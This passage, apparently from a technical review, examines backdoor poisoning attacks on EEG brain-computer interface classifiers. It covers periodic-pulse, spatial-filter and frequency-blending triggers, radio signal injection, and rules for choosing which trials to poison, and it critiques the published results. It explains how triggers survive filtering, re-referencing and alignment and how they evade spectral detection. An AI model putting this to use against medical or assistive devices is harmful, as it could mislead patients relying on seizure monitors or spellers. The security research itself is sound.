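Meng and colleagues introduced the first backdoor attack on an EEG-based brain-computer interface in a 2020 preprint and tested it further in a version published in 2023. Its trigger, which they call a narrow period pulse, is a faint rectangular pulse that repeats at a fixed interval. The pulse is simple enough that an attacker might be able to inject it during a live recording, and it resembles ordinary electrical interference, such as the 50 or 60 Hz hum that power lines leave in EEG recordings.

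### Shape and size

Four numbers define the trigger. The amplitude $a$ is the height of each pulse. The period $T$ is the time from the start of one pulse to the start of the next, and the duty cycle $d$ is the fraction of that time for which the pulse lasts. The phase $\phi$ is the delay before the first pulse. At time $t$, the trigger has the value

$$k(t)=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } nT+\phi\le t<nT+\phi+dT\ \text{ for some } n=0,1,2,\dots\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

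The attacker simply adds this to the recording, so $g(x,k)=x+k$. In the main experiments, every electrode received the same pulses at the same time.

The standard setting was a period of 0.2 seconds and a duty cycle of 10%, so each pulse lasted 20 milliseconds. At 128 samples per second, a pulse covers two or three samples. A 1.3-second trial contains six or seven pulses, depending on the phase.

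Meng and colleagues set the pulse amplitude to between 0.5% and 50% of the EEG's standard deviation, averaged across channels, depending on the dataset. These percentages appear to refer to the raw recording, before filtering, because they attribute the wide range to differences in raw signal size between datasets. A pulse with a low percentage is therefore not necessarily hard for the classifier to detect. For example, if slow drift gives a raw channel a standard deviation of 1,000 microvolts and filtering out the drift reduces it to 10, a 1% pulse would be 10 microvolts high, as large as the typical fluctuation in the filtered signal.

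Ordinary preprocessing did not remove the trigger, because short pulses spread their energy over many frequencies. A pulse every 0.2 seconds is equivalent to a constant offset plus waves at 5, 10, 15 Hz and so on. A filter that passes 1 to 40 Hz removes the offset but keeps about 89% of the power in the waves, so the pulses remain, with rounded corners. Even the 8 to 30 Hz filter in the 2020 motor-imagery experiment would keep about 63% of that power. Meng and colleagues show example trials before and after poisoning and judge that the poisoned ones look like normal EEG, but they did not ask EEG specialists to tell them apart.

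### Why a model learns the pulse

The brain activity that a BCI detects is weak in any single trial and differs between people, so even a good feature predicts the label only some of the time. In the training data, the pulse predicts its label every time. The model can also use the pulse to fit poisoned trials whose false labels don't match the brain activity.

Repetition makes up for the pulses' low amplitude. Suppose a 1.3-second trial has 56 electrodes and pulses 0.2 standard deviations high. Noise hides the pulses at any one point, but they cover about 17 time points on each electrode, or about 930 values. If the noise in these values were independent, averaging them would shrink it by a factor of 30, and the pulses would be six times the standard deviation of the remaining noise. Real EEG is strongly correlated between neighbouring electrodes and time points, so the gain is smaller,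 but a model that combines many points can still detect the pulses.

A regular pulse also helps an attacker who doesn't know when a trial starts. A single pulse could land anywhere in the trial or miss it, but with a regular pulse, some pulses always fall inside the trial. Only the phase is left to chance, and it can be off by at most one period.

To prepare the model for this, Meng and colleagues gave each poisoned trial a random phase between 0 and 0.8 of a period. The upper limit keeps each pulse from running into the next period. The model can then learn from the presence of the pulses but not from their exact position. Convolutional networks are well suited to this because they apply the same short filter at every time point. At test time, the attacker can switch the pulses on at any moment.

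With random phases, success rates were still much higher than the baselines across the models and datasets. The main comparison of amplitudes used the same pulse, with no random phase, in training and testing, which is easier for the attacker.

### One person's recordings as poison

Each run of the experiment used one person's recordings as poison, a second person's as the test set, and everyone else's as clean training data. Apart from the first person's recordings, the attacker had only basic information such as the number of channels, the sampling rate, the usual amplitude and the meaning of the labels. The researchers tested on each remaining person in turn, and repeated the procedure ten times with a randomly chosen person's recordings as poison.

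The 2023 version lowered the preprint's poisoning rate from about 10% to 5% and replaced its motor-imagery dataset, which covered two movements, with one that covers four: left hand, right hand, feet and tongue. Of the other two datasets, one records the brain's response to errors by a spelling device, and the other records the P300, a response that appears about 300 milliseconds after a rare event the person is waiting for.

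| 2023 version | Error response | Motor imagery | P300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| Electrodes | 56 | 22 | 32 |
| Length of a trial | 1.3 s | 2 s | 1 s |
| Clean training trials per run | about 2,750 | 4,032 | about 7,250 |
| Poisoned trials per run | about 137 | 202 | about 363 |
| Target class | "good feedback" | right hand | "target" image |
| Pulse amplitude, as a share of the standard deviation | 10–30% | 30–50% | 0.5–1.5% |
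| Runs | 150 | 80 | 70 |

The possible harm depends on the target class. A speller that classifies the EEG response to its own mistake as "good feedback" would keep the wrong letter. In the P300 task, six images flash in random order and the system identifies the one the person wants, so a false "target" classification could make it select the wrong image.

The 202 poisoned motor-imagery trials amount to about a third of one volunteer's recorded trials. If the attacker draws them evenly from the four movements, three quarters of them have false labels.

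### Success rates

Meng and colleagues tested three kinds of model on each dataset: EEGNet, a larger convolutional network called DeepCNN, and a traditional spatial filter followed by logistic regression. Without poisoning, the pulse rarely changed a model's output. After poisoning, accuracy on ordinary trials stayed very close to that of the clean models, and the attack success rate usually rose far above its baseline.

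The attack's success rate depended on the poisoning rate, which the researchers varied from 1% to 10%. On the error-response and motor-imagery data, poisoning 4% of trials (about 110 and 160 trials, respectively) was enough for an average success rate of 60%. On the P300 data, 1% gave an average of 80%, with about 70 poisoned trials among more than 7,000 clean ones. Accuracy on ordinary trials changed little over the whole range, so adding more poison hardly makes the attack easier to detect, at least for a defender who looks only at accuracy.

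The P300 models may have been easier to attack because their pulse was larger than its percentage suggests. If slow drift inflated the standard deviation of the raw P300 recordings, as in the example above, a 1% pulse could have been prominent after filtering. Meng and colleagues suggest only that hardware and experimental design caused the differences in raw signal size. Comparing the pulse with the EEG after filtering would show whether the pulse was more prominent in the P300 data.

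The attack was least effective against common spatial patterns (CSP) with logistic regression, the traditional method for motor imagery, which was more resistant than both networks on the same data. Meng and colleagues list better attacks on it as future work. It probably resists the pulses because it relies on signal power. CSP finds mixes of electrodes whose power differs most between classes, and logistic regression classifies the trial by those powers. Power doesn't capture the regular timing of the pulses, so they register only as a small increase. A pulse train with a 10% duty cycle and a height of 0.4 standard deviations raises a channel's variance by $0.1\times0.9\times0.4^2$, or 1.4%, and power varies by far more than that from trial to trial. The same reasoning suggests that CSP would be no safer than a network against a trigger that changes the power of a particular mix of electrodes.

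On the other two datasets, the traditional model used xDAWN, a spatial filter that enhances the brain's response to an event. Meng and colleagues identify only the CSP model as resistant, so using a traditional method does not seem to be enough to protect a model.

### Mismatched pulses

Equipment would rarely reproduce the training pulse exactly, so the attack has to tolerate some change in the pulse between training and use. Raising the pulse amplitude in either the poison or the test trials increased the success rate, and the two amplitudes did not have to match. On the P300 data, test amplitudes between 0.6% and 1.5% all worked about equally well. The drawback of raising the amplitude is that a strong pulse also disturbs unpoisoned models.

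The researchers also trained and tested with every pairing of nine pulse trains, which combined periods of 0.1, 0.2 and 1 second with duty cycles of 5%, 10% and 15%. With the two shorter periods, success rates were high even when the training and test pulses differed. The narrowest of these pulses lasted 5 milliseconds, less than the interval between two samples at 128 Hz. With the 1-second period, success was relatively low for both networks on the error-response and motor-imagery data. A trial of 1.3 seconds contains one or two such pulses, so the model has little repetition to rely on. These pulses are also up to 150 milliseconds wide, which makes them look more like the slow waves in ordinary EEG.

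### Pulses that cancel out

Many laboratories re-reference their EEG recordings by subtracting the average of all electrodes from each one. This common preprocessing step completely removes the basic version of the trigger, which adds the same pulse to every electrode, because the average contains that pulse too.

An attacker can avoid this by adding the pulse to only some of the electrodes. If a fraction $p$ of them carry the pulse $k$, the average contains $p\,k$, and subtracting it leaves $(1-p)\,k$ on those electrodes and $-p\,k$ on the others. With $p=0.2$, the chosen electrodes still carry four fifths of the pulse, and the others carry an inverted copy at one fifth of its amplitude. An attacker who knows that the laboratory uses a single reference electrode can add the pulse to that electrode alone, which makes it appear inverted on all the others.

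Meng and colleagues also tried pulses on a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the electrodes. The attack succeeded as often as it did with pulses on all electrodes, and sometimes more often. They don't explain why fewer electrodes should work better. Perhaps a model can more easily separate an uneven pattern across the scalp from disturbances that affect all electrodes alike. In further tests with EEGNet, average re-referencing and two cleaning methods that are more elaborate usually had little effect on the attack.

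### One trigger for each class

A single pulse can push a trial toward only one class, so an attacker who wants to choose the class during use needs a separate trigger for each. Meng and colleagues trained models with several triggers at once. In the motor-imagery data, the trigger was a pulse for the left hand, a sawtooth wave for the right hand, a sine wave for the tongue and a chirp (a wave whose frequency changes steadily) for the feet. Each trigger generally produced its own class much more often than it did in an unpoisoned model, though CSP was again resistant.

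An attacker who can trigger all four classes could steer a device that responds to the four movements, which would go considerably further than causing errors. That control would be only as reliable as the attack's success rates.

### Delivering a trigger through a sensor

A review led by Dongrui Wu called the pulse the most practical attack on a BCI to date. Wu is also the corresponding author on the pulse study, so the assessment is not independent. It is still fair as a comparison with earlier evasion attacks.

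Meng and colleagues added all their pulses to recorded data by computer. An attacker who publishes a dataset can do the same, but at test time the pulse would usually have to enter a live signal. The researchers suggest that electromagnetic interference near the electrodes could introduce the pulse, but leave building such an attack to future work. Jiang and colleagues, who used the same pulse, accept that a trigger has to be more controllable and repeatable than the artefacts that EEG picks up by accident.

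In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) used radio transmissions to put false brain waves into three EEG devices: a research system, an open-source board and a consumer headset. They made a virtual keyboard enter any character they wanted, crashed a drone, and made a meditation program report false mental states. According to Bagley and colleagues, the attack worked through walls at a range of about three metres, and a strong enough signal could completely override the user's own. The attacks imitated the brain activity that each interface was built to recognise and did not involve poisoned training data.

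Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023), in *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, studied how interference affects seizure detection. They placed an EEG cap on a watermelon, which has conductivity somewhat like a scalp's, and recorded the interference from an antenna about a metre away. They then scaled these recordings and added them by computer to the test part of a public dataset of 500 EEG segments.

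The study's six models, whose training had not been tampered with, were between 96.8% and 99.2% accurate on clean segments. An interfering square wave, the signal in the study closest to a pulse trigger, reduced accuracy to 24% for the worst model and 82% for the best. Noise in the frequency range of one type of brain wave reduced the accuracy of a random forest and a neural network to 20%, because they labelled every segment a seizure.

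These results support the idea that a pulse could get through, but they also show that interference can cause errors without any backdoor. The waveform may also change on the way. Hossen and colleagues found that a pure sine wave picked up additional frequencies in the EEG device. The poisoned models tolerated pulses with other amplitudes and periods, which could help an attacker, but Meng and colleagues tested this with clean rectangular pulses, and an amplifier can distort a pulse in ways that changing its amplitude or period does not.

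Evidence from heart signals is older. *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Differential Signaling* (2022) cites work by Kune and colleagues in which interference altered ECG measurements and made implanted devices give inappropriate shocks. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) also describes interference that prevented shocks. These attacks falsified the device's reading of the heart and did not depend on a flaw in a trained model.

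Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) give the clearest measurement of what an attack loses between simulation and a real sensor, in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*. They carried out an evasion attack on a neural network that sorts single heartbeats into five types, with full knowledge of the network. They computed two short disturbances, one meant to make any heartbeat look like a premature beat from the upper chambers of the heart and the other like a premature beat from the lower chambers. To allow for imprecise timing, they optimised each disturbance over random shifts, much as Meng and colleagues varied the phase of their pulse.

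In simulation, the two disturbances succeeded 65.4% and 56.2% of the time. For the physical test, the researchers wired a signal generator into the measuring circuit of one healthy participant and injected a disturbance 40 times during each two-minute recording. On average, this produced about five additional false beats of the first type and three of the second, success rates of roughly 12% and 8%. Five more false beats of the first type is a modest effect, because the network already detected about 12 per recording without any injection.

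Ono and colleagues blame hardware noise, errors in fitting the disturbance to the length of each heartbeat, and disturbances that landed on a peak of the signal. They add that a specialist who looked at the recording would probably be suspicious. They think the attacker would need access to the device and inside knowledge of the model, as a hospital employee might have.

A pulse backdoor might survive the move from simulation to a real circuit better than the ECG attack did. The ECG attack had to measure the heartbeat first to match its rhythm and size, whereas the pulse needs no such measurement and the poisoned model has been trained to respond to it. However, the pulse backdoor's success rates of 60% and 80% still come from simulation, as did the ECG attack's 65.4%, which fell to 12% on a real circuit.

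An attacker who can already override a user's brain signals by radio has less need of a backdoor. The backdoor would help by letting the attacker use a weaker signal that barely affects an unpoisoned model and doesn't have to imitate brain activity. To measure that advantage, researchers would have to send the same pulse to a person wearing an EEG cap and compare a poisoned model with a clean one, but no such experiment appears to have been published.

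## Triggers made from spatial filters and frequency content

A repeating pulse adds power to a recording only at evenly spaced frequencies. If the pulse is strong enough, a plot of power against frequency shows a row of peaks that ordinary brain activity rarely produces. Shifting the pulses in time does not move these peaks. A defender can make them clearer by averaging the spectra of many suspect trials, because brain activity varies from trial to trial while the pulse frequencies stay the same.

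In *Professor X*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) criticise the pulse for distorting the spectrum and propose a trigger taken from real EEG. Meng and colleagues (2024) mix the electrodes' signals with one another, which also avoids adding a foreign waveform.

### Mixing the electrodes

The trigger in this attack is a spatial filter, a square matrix $W$ with one row and one column for each electrode. The attacker multiplies the trial by it, so $g(x,W)=Wx$. If the matrix is close to the identity, each electrode keeps nearly all of its own signal and picks up a little from the others. For example, if two electrodes read 10 and −4 microvolts, a filter might change them to 9.8 and −5:

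$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.05\\-0.1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}10\\-4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}9.8\\-5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The filter applies the same matrix at every time point, so it adds no new frequencies to the trial. The attacker also doesn't need to know when a trial starts.

Meng and colleagues use such filters for both evasion and backdoor attacks, but they optimize the filter only for evasion. There, the attacker looks for one matrix that makes a finished model $f$ misclassify as many trials as possible while changing them little:

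$$\min_W\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[-\ell\big(f(Wx_i),\,y_i\big)+\kappa\,\lVert Wx_i-x_i\rVert^2\Big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's error on the correct label $y_i$, and the minus sign means that larger errors lower the objective. The second term penalises changes to the signal, with weight $\kappa$. To solve this problem, the attacker needs a trained model, either the victim's or a substitute.

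For the backdoor, the attacker draws a random matrix close to the identity matrix, filters some trials with it and changes their labels to the target class. Meng and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 5%. The attacker must know the number and order of the electrodes but needs no information about the victim's model.

A classifier can learn to recognise the slight change made by a spatial filter because neighbouring electrodes record nearly the same signal. Suppose the signal that two electrodes share has a variance of 100, and the difference between them has a variance of 1. If the filter leaks a tenth of the shared signal into the difference, it adds $0.1^2\times100=1$ to that variance, doubling it. Neither electrode's trace looks much different, but the trigger is clear to a model that examines the difference between them.

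Traditional methods based on signal power, which largely resisted the pulse, should therefore be more vulnerable to a spatial filter. The 93.6% success rate mentioned earlier came from a spatial-filter attack on a traditional classifier.

The alignment step used in transfer learning could weaken the trigger. If every trial from one person passes through the same filter, that person's average covariance changes, and the alignment removes the filter's effect except for a rotation of the aligned channels. An attacker can largely avoid this by filtering only a small share of the person's trials, because the average covariance then hardly changes.

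Meng and colleagues tested the attacks on three datasets from different BCI tasks, including error responses and the P300. They conclude that both attacks are effective. The training and test trials came from the same person in some experiments and from different people in others. In the printed results, the last row for the P300 data repeats the figures for the error-response data, apparently by mistake.

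They also call the attacks very easy to implement. The computation is easy, since it takes one matrix multiplication, but the attacker must read and rewrite the signals of all electrodes together. Malicious recording software could do this, but a radio signal aimed at the electrodes only adds interference and cannot mix their signals in chosen proportions.

Liu and colleagues instead write that the attack requires the whole training dataset and control over the victim's training, which would make it far less practical. The backdoor's random filter needs neither, so they appear to have mistaken it for the optimized filter used for evasion.

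Their own test therefore doesn't show how well the original method works. They adapted it to several target classes by learning one filter per class, using a model trained only on the attacker's data, and it succeeded at about chance level on all three of their datasets. Their objective has no term for the target class, so running it once per class may have produced nearly identical filters that the victim's model could not tell apart.

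### Borrowing frequencies from a real trial

*Professor X* uses one trigger for each class so that the attacker can choose any output. The attacker is a data provider who mixes poisoned trials into a dataset that a developer later trains on. All labels stay correct, which matters most for recordings that specialists can read. For example, a specialist could notice an epileptic seizure labelled as normal, because seizures have recognisable spikes and sharp waves.

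The attacker first picks one real trial from each class as that class's trigger, then chooses which electrodes and frequencies to alter for each trigger. In the main experiments, the attacker altered half of the electrodes and a tenth of the frequencies.

The alteration uses the Fourier transform, which describes each electrode's signal as a sum of waves. Every wave has an amplitude, its height, and a phase, its position in time. Let $A_x$ be the amplitudes of an ordinary trial, $A_t$ those of the trigger trial, and $M$ a mask with a 1 for each chosen combination of electrode and frequency and a 0 elsewhere. The new amplitudes are

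$$A'=\big[(1-\alpha)A_x+\alpha A_t\big]\odot M+A_x\odot(1-M),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. The attacker combines $A'$ with the ordinary trial's original phases and converts the result back into a signal. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.8.

If a 40 Hz wave at one electrode has an amplitude of 10 microvolts in the ordinary trial and 5 in the trigger trial, its amplitude in the poisoned trial is $0.2\times10+0.8\times5=6$ microvolts. The peaks of the wave still occur at the same moments. If the mask leaves this frequency out, the amplitude remains 10 microvolts.

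Blending also makes trials more alike at the chosen frequencies. If ordinary trials have amplitudes between 2 and 14 microvolts at 40 Hz, blending them with the same trigger narrows the range to between 4.4 and 6.8 microvolts, a fifth of its original width. The range shrinks by the same factor at every other position in the mask. The model can learn this repeated pattern of amplitudes, much as it learns a repeated pulse.

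During poisoning, the attacker blends each trigger only into trials of the class that trigger targets, so the labels stay correct. For example, a "happy" trigger goes only into happy trials. After the victim trains the model, the attacker can blend the same trigger into a sad trial to make the model classify it as happy.

### Learning which electrodes and frequencies to change

There are about $4.65\times10^{17}$ ways just to choose 31 of 62 electrodes, so trying every possible mask is impractical. Liu and colleagues search with a policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that makes choices more likely when they have led to good results.

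A small network receives the trigger trial and produces a score for each electrode and frequency, and the highest scores determine the mask. The attacker poisons some data with this mask, trains an EEG classifier on the result and calculates a reward:

$$R=\mathrm{CA}+2\,\mathrm{ASR}+0.3\,d+0.005\,m .$$

CA is clean accuracy, and both CA and ASR are fractions. In the last two terms, the chosen frequencies are numbered from low to high, $d$ is the smallest gap between any two of them, and $m$ is the lowest. A large $d$ spreads the trigger over the spectrum so that a filter for one band can't remove it. A large $m$ favours high frequencies, where EEG contains more environmental noise and changes are harder to see.

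With these weights, widening the smallest gap by one position counts as much as raising attack success by 15 percentage points, while moving the lowest frequency up by ten positions counts as much as a gain of only 2.5 points.

The attacker then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to the reward,

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(M),$$

where $\pi_\theta(M)$ is the probability that the network chooses mask $M$ and $\eta$ is the step size. The whole procedure runs for 250 rounds, and the attacker keeps the best mask. It took between 1.8 and 5.2 hours per dataset. A genetic algorithm, which improves masks by recombining and mutating them, took 10 to 30.5 hours and did no better.

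Of the published EEG backdoors, this search comes closest to solving the bilevel problem, because the attacker trains a model with each mask and judges the mask by the resulting model. But the attacker optimizes only the mask and fixes the trigger trials, the value of $\alpha$ and the number of poisoned trials beforehand, so a better attack may exist.

In the published algorithm, the attacker trains a model in every round on the developer's other data as well as the poison. This requires more knowledge than the role of data provider suggests, since a volunteer who contributes one recording does not have those other data, though someone who publishes an entire dataset does. Knowing the victim's network is less important. When Liu and colleagues learned a mask on one of their three networks and attacked another, the success rate fell by at most about 7 percentage points.

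### Results on emotion, movement and epilepsy

Liu and colleagues attacked EEGNet, the larger DeepCNN and a recurrent network, which processes a signal step by step. The emotion data come from people watching film clips meant to make them happy, sad or neither. The motor-imagery data cover four movements, and the epilepsy data have one class each for the periods before, during, after and far from a seizure. All trials last one second. Each run divided the people among poison, test and training data, as in the pulse experiments.

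| EEGNet | Emotion | Motor imagery | Epilepsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 15 | 9 | 23, in ten groups |
| Classes | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Accuracy expected from guessing | 33.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Accuracy of the unpoisoned model | 47.7% | 32.7% | 50.8% |
| Accuracy of the backdoored model on clean trials | 53.5% | 32.3% | 47.7% |
| Attack success, learned mask | 85.7% | 100.0% | 94.4% |
| Attack success, random mask | 77.1% | 85.7% | 72.1% |

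The attack succeeded 83% to 100% of the time across all three networks. Random masks also worked well, which means that much of the effect comes from blending in a real trial. Searching for a mask instead of choosing one at random raised the success rate by 9 to 22 percentage points for EEGNet. An attacker without the developer's data could settle for a random mask.

The 100% figure is for a classifier that barely works. An unpoisoned EEGNet identified the imagined movement in 32.7% of trials, when guessing would give 25%. It had learned little from the brain activity, so the trigger was by far the best predictor available. A device this inaccurate would also be of little use to its owner. The result is weak evidence of how the trigger would perform against a classifier that had learned the task well.

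Another table in the same paper lists a 36.7% success rate for motor imagery at every share of electrodes from 10% to 100%. The main results, however, report a 100% success rate at the standard share of 50%. The ten identical values suggest a copying error, but nothing in the paper resolves the contradiction.

The paper also gives inconsistent poisoning rates. It labels the main results as 40%, but in the comparison of search methods it labels the same EEGNet success rates as 10%. A separate test of different rates suggests that 40% is correct.

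| Stated poisoning rate | Emotion | Motor imagery | Epilepsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56.6% | 100.0% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 71.8% | 100.0% | 73.4% |
| 20% | 77.3% | 100.0% | 79.9% |
| 30% | 82.9% | 100.0% | 75.6% |
| 40% | 84.9% | 100.0% | 94.4% |

Even a 40% poisoning rate can't be a share of all training trials, as the paper's definition implies, because all the poisoned trials come from one person. In the motor-imagery data, six or seven other people supply the clean training trials, so all of one person's trials would equal at most about 17% of the clean ones. Liu and colleagues most likely poisoned 40% of that person's trials. This would equal roughly 3% to 7% of the clean training data, depending on the dataset, which is close to the 5% that Meng and colleagues used.

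On this reading, the 5% setting would mean that about 58 poisoned motor-imagery trials, about 14 per movement, gave complete control over a model trained on around 7,000 or 8,000 clean ones. The weak classifier may explain part of this surprising result, but an independent replication would be valuable. The epilepsy results also vary widely for no clear reason, falling from 83.4% at a stated rate of 25% to 75.6% at 30%, then rising to 91.0% at 35%.

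### How much of the success comes from the backdoor

Liu and colleagues blend every trigger into every test trial, including the trigger for the trial's own class. The trigger's target is therefore already the correct answer in one third of their emotion tests and one quarter of the others. If the model got all of these right, the attack would succeed on about 79% of the remaining tests for emotion and 93% for epilepsy. These rates are still high, and they are fairer to compare with studies that leave out trials from the target class.

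The lack of a measured baseline is a more serious problem. For all nine unpoisoned models, the paper lists a success rate of exactly one third with three classes and one quarter with four. A model that ignored the triggers completely would have these rates, because it would give the same answer to a trial whichever trigger was added, and that answer would match exactly one of the possible target classes. Real triggers would be unlikely to leave all nine models completely unaffected, so Liu and colleagues probably calculated the rates instead of running the triggers through the clean models.

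This matters more for *Professor X* than for a pulse trigger, because a trigger taken from a seizure recording contains some of the seizure's real frequency content, which a clean model may have learned to recognise. If so, some of the 94.4% attack success rate could come from ordinary evasion, which doesn't depend on poisoning.

The published algorithm also scores each mask on the test set. If Liu and colleagues used the same trials for their final results, choosing the best of 250 masks makes those results look somewhat better than they would be on new data. The random masks were not selected this way, so their 72% to 86% is a more cautious estimate of what the attack achieves.

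Another weakness of the epilepsy experiment is that the model may have been tested on patients whose data was also used to train it. The patients had contributed very different amounts of data, so Liu and colleagues pooled the 41,336 segments into ten groups and treated each group as one person. Segments from one patient could have ended up in several groups.

### A trigger that uses both space and frequency

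*Spatialspectral-Backdoor* (Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas and selects which channels to alter. On public datasets from BCI competitions, it reached an average attack success rate of 97.12% with a clean accuracy of 85.16%. The attacked models were far more accurate on clean data than the motor-imagery models attacked with *Professor X*, so the high success rate is harder to attribute to a model that had learned almost nothing except the trigger.

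EEG accuracy depends heavily on the number of classes and on whether the training data includes the person being tested. The difference in clean accuracy therefore doesn't show which attack is stronger, and a comparison would need to hold both factors constant.

In a July 2026 review of the field, Bagley and colleagues name EEG foundation models as an attack surface that researchers have yet to address. Developers pre-train these large networks on many people's recordings and then adapt them to particular tasks. A backdoor that survived adaptation could reach many devices at once, but the experiments with filters and frequency triggers described here all used small networks or traditional classifiers trained for one task.

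### Comparing the triggers

Papers on newer triggers still compare them with the pulse from Meng (2023). The success rates below come from different datasets and were counted in different ways, so they cannot be used to rank the attacks.

| | Pulse | Random spatial filter | *Professor X* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed to make the poison | Basic facts about the recordings | Number and order of electrodes | Training data and a substitute model, or neither with a random mask |
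| Labels | Changed to the target class | Changed to the target class | Kept correct |
| Target classes | One per pulse; up to four with different waveforms | One | All three or four |
| Poisoning rate | 1–10% | 5% in the main tests | Stated as 40%; probably 3–7% of the training data |
| Reported success | About 60% on two datasets at a rate of 4%, and 80% on a third at 1% | 93.6% for one traditional classifier, with a baseline of 38.6% | 83–100%, including trials already in the target class |
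| Access needed during use | Possibly only a signal near the electrodes | The data stream from all electrodes | The digital recording of the whole trial |

Liu and colleagues also tried pulses that differed between classes only in amplitude. Against EEGNet, these succeeded 78% to 83% of the time, less often than *Professor X* on every dataset. Against DeepCNN on the epilepsy data, they succeeded more often than *Professor X* (88.5% compared with 82.8%). The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to pulses, because a model can more easily confuse two amplitudes than the four different waveforms that Meng and colleagues used.

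The newer triggers are less conspicuous in the spectrum but harder to deliver. To use *Professor X*, the attacker must have the complete one-second trial before they can calculate its Fourier transform and alter it. In a live system, this requires control of the software between the amplifier and the classifier. Someone with that much control could often replace the classifier's output, so the backdoor is most useful to an attacker who can alter the signal but not the later stages.

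Liu and colleagues also suggest a legitimate use, in which a company that sells EEG data poisons each customer's copy with a different trigger. If a model built by someone who never bought the data responds to one of these triggers, the company can tell which customer leaked the data.

### Whether specialists can see the changes

Liu and colleagues call their trigger invisible and support this only with plots. They did not have a specialist try to pick out the poisoned trials. One set of plots shows epilepsy trials before and after adding the trigger, with the difference between them, and the two versions look almost the same. Another uses t-SNE, which places similar trials close together on a two-dimensional map, and the poisoned trials fall among the real ones.

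The plots also show that how visible the attack is depends on which frequencies the attacker changes. When Liu and colleagues removed the reward for high frequencies, the altered trials became conspicuous. A random mask isn't weighted toward high frequencies either, so the version of the attack that requires the least knowledge may also be the easiest to notice.

The evidence for the spatial filter is weaker still. Meng and colleagues also rely on plots, but these show the optimized evasion filter rather than the random backdoor filter. The evasion filter's objective penalises changes to the signal, whereas the backdoor filter has no such penalty and its changes stay small only because the attacker picks a matrix near the identity.

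A change can be easy to see even when the average squared difference is small. In a trial with 1,000 samples, moving one sample by five standard deviations adds as much to that average as moving every sample by 0.16 standard deviations. Moving the single sample produces an obvious spike, while the small shift across all samples might pass for noise.

Bagley and colleagues repeat the claim that *Professor X*-style poisoned trials are visually indistinguishable from clean ones, but they don't test it with human readers, so the claim still rests on the original plots. The ECG evasion study described earlier used a better test, in which two medical specialists looked at its altered recordings.

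In a comparable EEG test, specialists would sort a mixture of clean and poisoned recordings without knowing how many were poisoned. The recordings should be of realistic length, because clinicians usually read EEG about ten seconds at a time, and altering one-second segments separately might leave small jumps where they meet.

Even if a trigger is perfectly hidden, the model's wrong output could reveal the attack during use. Liu and colleagues warn that an attacker could make an epilepsy monitor report a normal state during a seizure. But *Professor X* leaves the phases, half of the electrodes and most of the frequencies unchanged, so a clinician looking at the recording would probably still see the seizure and realize that the monitor was wrong, though a patient relying on the monitor at home would not.

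## Which samples to poison, and how many

Meng and colleagues focused on the pulse and chose at random which of one person's trials to add it to. An attacker who publishes a whole dataset has thousands of trials to choose from. Jiang and colleagues, in work first published in a journal in 2023, tested whether choosing well makes a backdoor easier to plant. They named their method active poisoning after active learning, in which a developer saves effort by labelling only the most informative examples.

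Every poisoned trial comes from outside the target class and gets a false label, and the victim aligns the borrowed recordings before training.

### Why the trigger survives alignment

Alignment multiplies each of a person's trials by $C^{-1/2}$, where $C$ is that person's average covariance matrix. Write a poisoned trial as $X+\mathbf 1k^{\top}$, where $k$ lists the pulse's value at each time point and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones that copies it to every electrode. Alignment turns this into

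$$C^{-1/2}\big(X+\mathbf 1k^{\top}\big)=C^{-1/2}X+\big(C^{-1/2}\mathbf 1\big)k^{\top}.$$

Alignment changes the strength of the waveform $k$ on each channel but not its timing. It cannot cancel the pulse, because $C^{-1/2}$ is invertible and so never maps a nonzero pattern to zero. Average re-referencing is not invertible, so it can remove a pulse that all electrodes share.

The poison also has little influence on $C$. A pulse as high as the signal's standard deviation, switched on a fifth of the time, raises a trial's power by about 20%. If 5% of a person's trials contain the pulse, that person's average power rises by about 1%.

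A different kind of alignment disrupted the attack much more. When the new user's movements only partly match the borrowed ones, a developer can transform each class of borrowed trials with its own matrix, so that the class's average covariance matches that of a class in the new user's data. Jiang and colleagues borrowed left-hand and right-hand trials for a user who imagined tongue and right-hand movements. They poisoned 20% of the borrowed trials, four times their usual rate, but EEGNet assigned only 20% to 29% of triggered trials to the target class. They suggest that the separate matrices distort the trigger. The new user's trials don't pass through those matrices, so the pulse's pattern across the electrodes differs between training and use. The paper gives no success rate for an unpoisoned model in this test, so the backdoor may not account for all of the 20% to 29%.

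### Rules for choosing trials

One method is to poison the trials that lie farthest from their nearest neighbours, so that the model learns the trigger across the whole range of inputs. But an isolated trial is often an outlier, such as one spoiled by a blink. To avoid outliers, the attacker can instead group the trials into as many clusters as there are trials to poison, then poison the one closest to each cluster's centre.

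These two rules use no labels or predictions, which is why Jiang and colleagues call them unsupervised. But they measured distances between features taken from just before the network's final layer, so in practice the rules also required a trained model.

Under another rule, the attacker trains a classifier on the clean recordings and poisons the trials that it most confidently places outside the target class. Suppose a linear classifier gives ordinary non-target trials scores between −4 and 0, and chooses the target class above 0. It can fit a poisoned trial that started at −0.5 by learning that the trigger adds a little over 0.5. If the trial started at −4, the classifier has to learn that the trigger adds more than 4, which is enough to push every other trial over the boundary too.

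The last basic rule picks the trials that would change the model least. For logistic regression, the change caused by a trial $x$ with label $y$ is roughly proportional to

$$c(x)=\big(f(x)-y\big)\,x,$$

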